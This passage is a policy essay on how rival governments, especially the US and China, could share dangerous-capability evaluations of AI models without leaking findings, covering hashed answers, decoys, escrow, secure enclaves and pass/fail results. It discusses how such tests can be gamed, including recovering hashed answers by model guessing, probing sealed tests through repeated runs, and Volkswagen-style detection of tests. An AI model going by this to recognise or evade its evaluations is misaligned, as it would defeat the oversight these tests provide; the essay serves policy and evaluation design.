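Under the first policy, a rival can tell roughly where the government's secrets lie from the list of exclusions. The rival can also be fairly sure that the government has found nothing dangerous in the domains it shares. Similarly, in *Halkin*, it was useful to know whose messages the NSA had not acquired.

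Under the third policy, the rival learns nothing from the exclusion because the government would have made it anyway. Under the second, the rival learns almost nothing from an exclusion, but it does learn something from an exception. If the government shares a test from a category it nearly always keeps secret, the rival's estimate falls to 11%.

Withholding a narrow set of tests usually reveals more than withholding a broad one. If, before the NSA's encryption warning, US officials had offered China every cyber test except those on code-breaking, the exception would have hinted at the AI companies' secret progress in code-breaking. Withholding all cyber tests would have revealed much less, since any government might want to keep those from a rival.

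But broad exclusions remove the tests that rivals have most reason to discuss. The United States wanted to talk to China about AI-directed cyberattacks, and Bucknall and colleagues use offensive cyber skills as their example of a sensitive subject. An exchange limited to tests for false and biased answers would be safer but would do little to reduce the danger of cyberattacks. The two governments could still share software for running tests, or research on how to make tests more reliable. These would help each side do its own cyber testing without revealing what it tests for.

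Both governments already have findings, so it is too late for either to draw up a list of subjects to exclude beforehand. They could instead adopt a list written by someone else for another purpose, such as the four risks in the European Union's code of practice. A government that excluded all four would reveal little, because the list doesn't depend on its findings. It would then need to keep to the list. If it shared its tests on a subject for a year and suddenly stopped, the change would be a clue, as the correction to the Secure Hash Standard was.

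The questions officials ask in the talks can reveal as much as the tests they withhold. If an American delegation repeatedly asked how China tests models for one kind of laboratory work, that would suggest the US government was worried about the subject. Officials could reduce this risk by asking the same prepared questions about every domain.

### When a leaked finding would reassure a rival

So far, the aim has been to keep a rival from learning anything, but governments sometimes want a rival to know what they can or can't do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman write that an arms control agreement needs enough monitoring to show each side that the other is complying, but that the same monitoring may expose a state's forces so fully that it becomes less secure. They argue that agreements are rare because few forms of monitoring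 can show compliance without exposing too much.

The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues discuss, handles this trade-off by limiting what each side can see. Members may fly unarmed planes over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country can inspect the plane before the flight or supply its own plane instead.

An AI agreement would face the same trade-off. Suppose the United States and China each promised not to release models above a certain level of cyber capability. A weak test would reassure neither side, because a low score might only mean that the testers had failed to elicit the model's full capability. A strong test with detailed results would show each side which attacks the other's models could carry out. If both sides trusted the test, learning only that a model had stayed below the agreed level would reassure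 them and reveal much less. Sealed testing environments are one possible way to provide that trust.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off concerns states that are trying to reach an agreement. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states that are racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance k is its capability minus its safety. State 1's chance of winning is:

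P = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The parameter m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. The winner uses the technology, and the chance of a disaster that harms both states is 1 minus the winner's safety. A state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory at 1 minus the "enmity" between them. With enmity of 0.9, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.1.

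The effect of information is easiest to see in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. If both capabilities are public, the leader has to stay just far enough ahead that its rival won't try to overtake it. If the leader's safety is s, the rival gets 0.1s by losing, so it won't cut its own safety below 0.1s to win. The leader can therefore set s so that s − 0.1s equals its lead in capability, which makes its safety equal to that lead divided by 0.9. If each state knows only its own capability, the winner's safety in the model equals its own capability divided by 1.9.

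| Capabilities of the two states | Chance of disaster if both capabilities are public | Chance of disaster if each state knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 and 0.72 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.95 and 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.20 and 0.30 | 0% | 37% |

Revealing capabilities makes the race more dangerous when the states are equally capable, because each will give up all its safety for the smallest advantage. When one state is far ahead, revealing them makes the race safer, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead and the other state has little hope of winning.

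The race is less dangerous when luck matters more, because cutting safety then improves a state's chances less. In one set of simulations with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge reduced the overall danger when m was below about 6 and increased it when m was higher.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that states take at least as much risk when they know their own capability as when they know no one's. Shared tests could therefore increase risk-taking, because a rival can run them on its own models to learn how capable they are. But the effect is probably small for the United States and China, which already have many ways to test their models.

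Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Convincing evidence of the true number might have prevented the build-up. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, made the United States speed up because it showed that the two countries were in a close race.

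Emery-Xu and colleagues cite South Africa's nuclear programme as an example of secrecy that prevented a race. South Africa assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. Their cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the cases are weak evidence that the model is right. South Africa's neighbours, for example, may have lacked the means to compete.

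If the model is roughly right, a leaked finding would reassure a rival if it credibly showed that a feared AI model was much weaker than the rival had assumed. It would do the most harm if it showed that the two sides were nearly equal at a time when both believed a small lead would decide the race. The United States and China may be in the second situation, since the British comparison of cyber skills put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 only about four months behind a leading closed model.

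It is harder to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to see a race as more decisive when progress is fast and predictable. In 2023, they warned against hype about language models and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Models have improved so quickly since then that governments may now believe, rightly or wrongly, that a small lead matters a great deal.

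A rival that infers a finding from a test's design may learn that the other side has probably found something, but not how capable the model is, and it may assume the worst. The US Air Force was in a similar position in 1957. A government that expects this might do better to reveal the actual result, if the rival could verify it and it was less alarming than the rival's guess.

The model also has limits that matter for the talks, since it treats each state's capability as fixed and doesn't let states make agreements or choose what to disclose. It also leaves out dangers from outside the race, such as criminals. If American testers discovered that a widely available AI model could guide somebody through making a pathogen, China would have as much reason as the United States to act, and a warning would reveal little about which country was ahead. The United States could give that warning explicitly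 through the new incident channel. If China instead had to infer the danger from a new American biology test, it might mistake the test for a sign of a weapons programme.

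## Sealed tests and fixed test lists

Evaluators can work with a partner they don't fully trust by hiding parts of a test, or by agreeing on its design before either side has a finding to protect. The methods hide different things, and nearly all make the test less rigorous in some way.

### Hashed answers

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing a test's questions while keeping its answers secret. The method uses a hash function (SHA-1 is one example), which always turns the same text into the same hash. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the text. Websites use hash functions to check passwords without storing them.

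To make such a test, experts write questions in their own fields and hash the answers. An auditor collects the questions and hashes, then sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they can and hash those answers too. If enough experts answered a question and their hashes match, the auditor keeps it. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the hashed answers. A developer who wants to test a model hashes the model's answers and counts the matches.

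The auditor can therefore check that the experts agree without reading their answers. But changing one character of an answer changes the whole hash, so every question needs one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. This rules out tasks with many possible solutions, such as breaking into a network.

Anyone can try to recover an answer by guessing. If the answer is yes or no, hashing both words reveals it. Bricman's main defence is a slow hash function, which takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. The experts also mix each question into its answer before hashing, so an attacker can't prepare one table of hashes and use it on every question.

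These defences work only if there are many plausible answers. In the parking example, if the answer is the last two digits of a serial number, one core could try all 100 possibilities in 100 minutes. A list of 100,000 chemical names would take one core 69 days, but 100 rented cores would finish it in 17 hours.

An AI model can shorten the search by suggesting likely answers. If a model is right in only 3% of independent attempts, 100 attempts have a 95% chance of including the right answer, which can then be identified by checking each attempt against the published hash. Bricman concedes that only slow hashing and the mixed-in question protect against this, and says they are meant to make an attack unattractive rather than impossible. The protection is therefore weakest when a model almost has the dangerous knowledge, which is also when a test would be most useful. The method also doesn't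 stop a developer from lying about its score.

Hashing the answers does almost nothing to hide a finding, because the questions still reveal the domain and much of the threat model. A reader can estimate the questions' difficulty by running public models on them and checking the answers against the hashes. The questions may also create an attention hazard by pointing readers to a threat. Bricman cites an article about an al-Qaeda hard drive as evidence that the group took up biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly expressed concern about how easy they were to make.

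### Decoy questions and trusted third parties

Someone who writes sensitive evaluations has objected that the questions alone contain too much dangerous information. For example, a question about how to overcome a particular obstacle in making a pathogen reveals that the obstacle exists and matters.

The person who raised the objection suggested that an evaluator could hide the real questions among many less relevant decoys, but thought some questions would be unsafe to publish among any plausible number of them. Bricman also considered decoys and pointed out that they make scores harder to interpret. If only 10 of 100 questions test dangerous capabilities, a model could score 90% while missing all ten, and a model that goes from solving none of them to solving all of them gains only ten points.

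An evaluator with a private list of the real questions could score them separately, but ten questions give only a rough result. For a model that solves about half of them, the standard error is 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 real questions.

Decoy topics can hide which topic a finding concerns if they are convincing. Suppose a finding prompted one of the ten topics in a published test. A reader who knows this but can't tell the topics apart gives each a 10% chance of being the real one. An expert who can dismiss seven as harmless gives each of the other three a 33% chance. Good decoys therefore have to look dangerous, and some may give criminals ideas.

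Bricman also suggests locking later questions so that a reader must answer the first batch correctly to get the key to the next. This would hide most of the test from amateurs but not from a rival government's experts.

The objector preferred an escrow organisation, a third party that both sides trust. The evaluator would send it the questions, and the developer would send it a copy of the model. The escrow organisation would run the test on its own secure computers, report the result, and prove that it had deleted everything else. Because large models are hard to move, an inspector might instead run the test in the developer's data centre and make sure nobody kept the records.

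Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that a neutral intermediary needs no new technology. However, developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would need confidence that the intermediary was unbiased. The intermediary would also hold both sides' secrets, which would make it an attractive target for spies. It is hard to name an organisation that both the US and Chinese governments would trust with this material. Even AISI, an experienced tester, is still improving its defences. In October 2026, it published an update on security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

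### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can do much of the third party's job. It encrypts everything in its memory with keys that even the cloud company running the computer can't read. The chip uses a secret number set at the factory to sign a hash of the software it is running, and both sides check that this hash matches the program they approved. The developer then sends in the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), and the evaluator sends in the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the result that both sides agreed to share, and shuts down.

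AISI and Anthropic ran an early trial of this idea in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. It used public stand-ins for real secrets: GPT-2, an old and small language model, and five rows of a biology dataset. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing what to run. Bucknall and colleagues cited the trial in their assessment of the risks of cooperation between rival states, as a sign that evaluators could keep test data private.

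In the trial, AISI could still see the model's architecture, and Anthropic could still see AISI's evaluation code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a later prototype that runs safety benchmarks in Amazon's enclaves.

The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026, when outside evaluators tested one of Google's Gemini models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Double Blind Evals*. AVERI, an institute that studies how to audit AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with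 its own private questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the model's responses, and the evaluators did not see the weights.

Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost. The main expense is people's time, because both sides have to negotiate legal agreements and review each other's code. That code may contain secrets too, so the software lets each side black out parts of it. The enclave then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google's model relied on proprietary functions that were too much work to replace, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect.

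AVERI also had to trust Google more than an ideal enclave would require. The protection is meant to hold unless the cloud company and the chipmaker collude, but Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, and its services also verified the chip's signature. In an evaluation shared by the United States and China, the chipmaker would also be a problem, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American.

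Enclaves have technical weaknesses too. *Attestable Audits* mentions several known kinds of attack on them, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could leak details of a large model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes AI chips that would release only a test's final result and prove that the evaluator had tested the right model.

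An enclave hides the questions, so a developer can't read them for clues about what the evaluator has found. But the developer may still know who requested the test and when, and any score it receives is a clue to how hard the test is.

A developer that can repeat the test could learn much more. For example, if it submits a model that answers only code-breaking questions and the model scores 12%, at least 12% of the questions concern code-breaking. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) warns of this leak from running a secret test too many times. An evaluator can limit the number of runs or, as the 2026 system allows, be the only one to receive the result.

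### Yes-or-no results

Evaluators can also release less of the result, such as a pass or fail instead of a score. A score on forty puzzles has 41 possible values and can carry up to 5.4 bits of information, while a pass or fail carries at most one bit.

Researchers have worked on this idea for decades to help inspectors verify nuclear disarmament. An inspector wants to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but its owner wants to keep the design secret. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes an approach that measures characteristics such as plutonium mass. An information barrier, made of electronics or software, hides the measurements and shows the inspector only whether the object passed each check.

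Vavrek and colleagues identify problems that also apply to AI tests. It is very hard to prove that the barrier has no hidden functions. Because the checks must describe real warheads, the list of characteristics itself "may constitute sensitive information". A yes-or-no AI test has the same weakness, since it hides the score but not the evaluator's reason for choosing the subject. And if the list of checks is incomplete, a fake warhead could pass them all.

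Newer methods avoid the list by comparing the object with a warhead the inspector already trusts, such as one from a randomly chosen missile. For both measurements, the owner places a sheet of material in the path of the beam and keeps its exact composition secret. The inspector can see whether the two results match but can't work out what is in either warhead. In an experiment, Vavrek and colleagues used this method to tell a uranium stand-in for a warhead from a lead fake. But some information can still leak. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) warns that an inspector might detect a material they didn't know the warhead contained.

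Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, made the barrier easier to trust by building it from about 500 ordinary electronic parts, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal. The device counts neutrons that arrive within two short time windows and discards all other signals. It distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, although Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still tamper with the parts or the detector. AI evaluators can't copy this solution because a large model needs chips with billions of microscopic transistors.

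Two governments could check only whether a new model outperforms a public reference model on a sealed test, so neither would have to disclose a score or a threshold. But comparing the new model with many different references would gradually reveal how capable it is.

### Lists agreed in advance

In Kowitt and colleagues' scheme, the two sides would choose the time windows during treaty negotiations, before any inspection. Partners in AI testing could also agree in advance on domains, difficulty bands and a schedule for revisions. If they kept to the agreement, the design would not depend on anything they found later, so readers could learn nothing about those findings from it.

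Suppose several towns agree in January to test AI models on forging parking permits, bus passes and library cards, using puzzles of one, three and five steps. In March, one town catches a forger who used a chatbot. Its tests stay the same, so the other towns can't learn about the forger from them.

The following January's revision could still reflect the March discovery. To prevent that, the towns could revise the tests by a rule that uses only public information, such as replacing a difficulty band once public models solve 90% of it. The original list may also reveal what each town knew when it proposed its items. The towns could reduce that leak by taking the list from a public standard.

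A fixed list can leave a new danger untested. If partners revise the list once a year, a danger that appears at a random time stays off it for six months on average. A rule based on public information would exclude a secret danger for even longer. A list limited to the usual chemical, biological and cyber risks would have excluded Anthropic's drone tests.

A predictable test is also easier to cheat. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software made the emission controls underperform outside the test. AI developers may not need such software, because they usually know when somebody is testing their models. Partners could make cheating harder by fixing the domains and difficulty bands but keeping the questions secret in an enclave.

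If a partner adds an urgent test in breach of the agreement, readers will probably guess why. Suppose the partner would do this in 30% of years in which it had a dangerous new finding, but in only 1% of other years. The likelihood ratio is 30, so an exception raises a reader's estimate of the probability of such a finding from 20% to 88%. In the earlier example, a developer that built a permit suite without any such agreement raised the estimate only to 40%, because it could have had many innocent reasons, most of which the agreement removes.

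Partners could reserve a place for one extra subject in every round of tests. A partner with an urgent finding would use the place to test the subject of that finding, and a partner without one would draw a subject at random from twenty candidates. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a partner has an urgent finding, which is equally likely to concern any of the twenty. When the partner announces its subject, someone reading the announcement would still put the chance that it has a finding at 20%. But their estimate that it has a finding on that particular subject would rise from 1% to 20%, so they would still learn where to look. Most rounds would also spend time on a subject that nobody was especially worried about.

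A government could instead run the urgent test privately and leave the shared list unchanged. Its partners would then get no warning unless it warned them directly.

### The cost in rigour

| Measure | What it hides | What a reader may still learn | Main cost to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed answers | Answers that are hard to guess | The questions, and so the domain and difficulty | Every question needs one exact answer |
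| Decoy questions | Which questions matter | The range of topics, and the real ones if the decoys are weak | Scores are less precise |
| Trusted third party | Each side's material from the other | The result | The evaluator may be unable to adapt the test |
| Secure enclave | The questions and the weights | The score, and clues from repeated runs | Changes to the test need approval |
| Yes-or-no result | The exact score | The subject, and whether the model passed | Experts have little detail to check |
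| Fixed list | Findings made after the agreement | What partners knew beforehand, and any exceptions | New dangers may go untested |

These drawbacks add to the limits that developers already place on evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its output. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is complete and lets the evaluator retrain the model. With more access, an evaluator is less likely to miss a dangerous capability or overestimate one.

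More access also gives the evaluator more to leak. For example, word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry one company's secrets to another. The paper argues that safeguards can probably control these risks, and that enclaves could one day allow deep access without exposing the model. The tools first need to become more efficient and less of a burden on staff.

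Evaluators already have little time. According to the paper, AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an evaluator wanted to try 40 elicitation methods in an enclave and each needed separate approval, this would take about 19 hours at the pace of the 2024 trial, nearly all of it spent on approvals. An evaluator in a hurry would try fewer methods, and a low score would then be weaker evidence that the model was safe.

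Hiding the evaluator's methods from the developer can also make a test worse. Commenting on an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, who quote this comment, reply that developers could provide much of that help by giving evaluators more access and information, which would keep the evaluators independent.

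They also suggest that evaluators seal tests that draw on national security information and be more open about the rest. That would limit the drawbacks of secrecy to the subjects where secrecy matters most. But partners would need to choose those subjects in advance, since sealing a test later would hint at a dangerous-capability finding.
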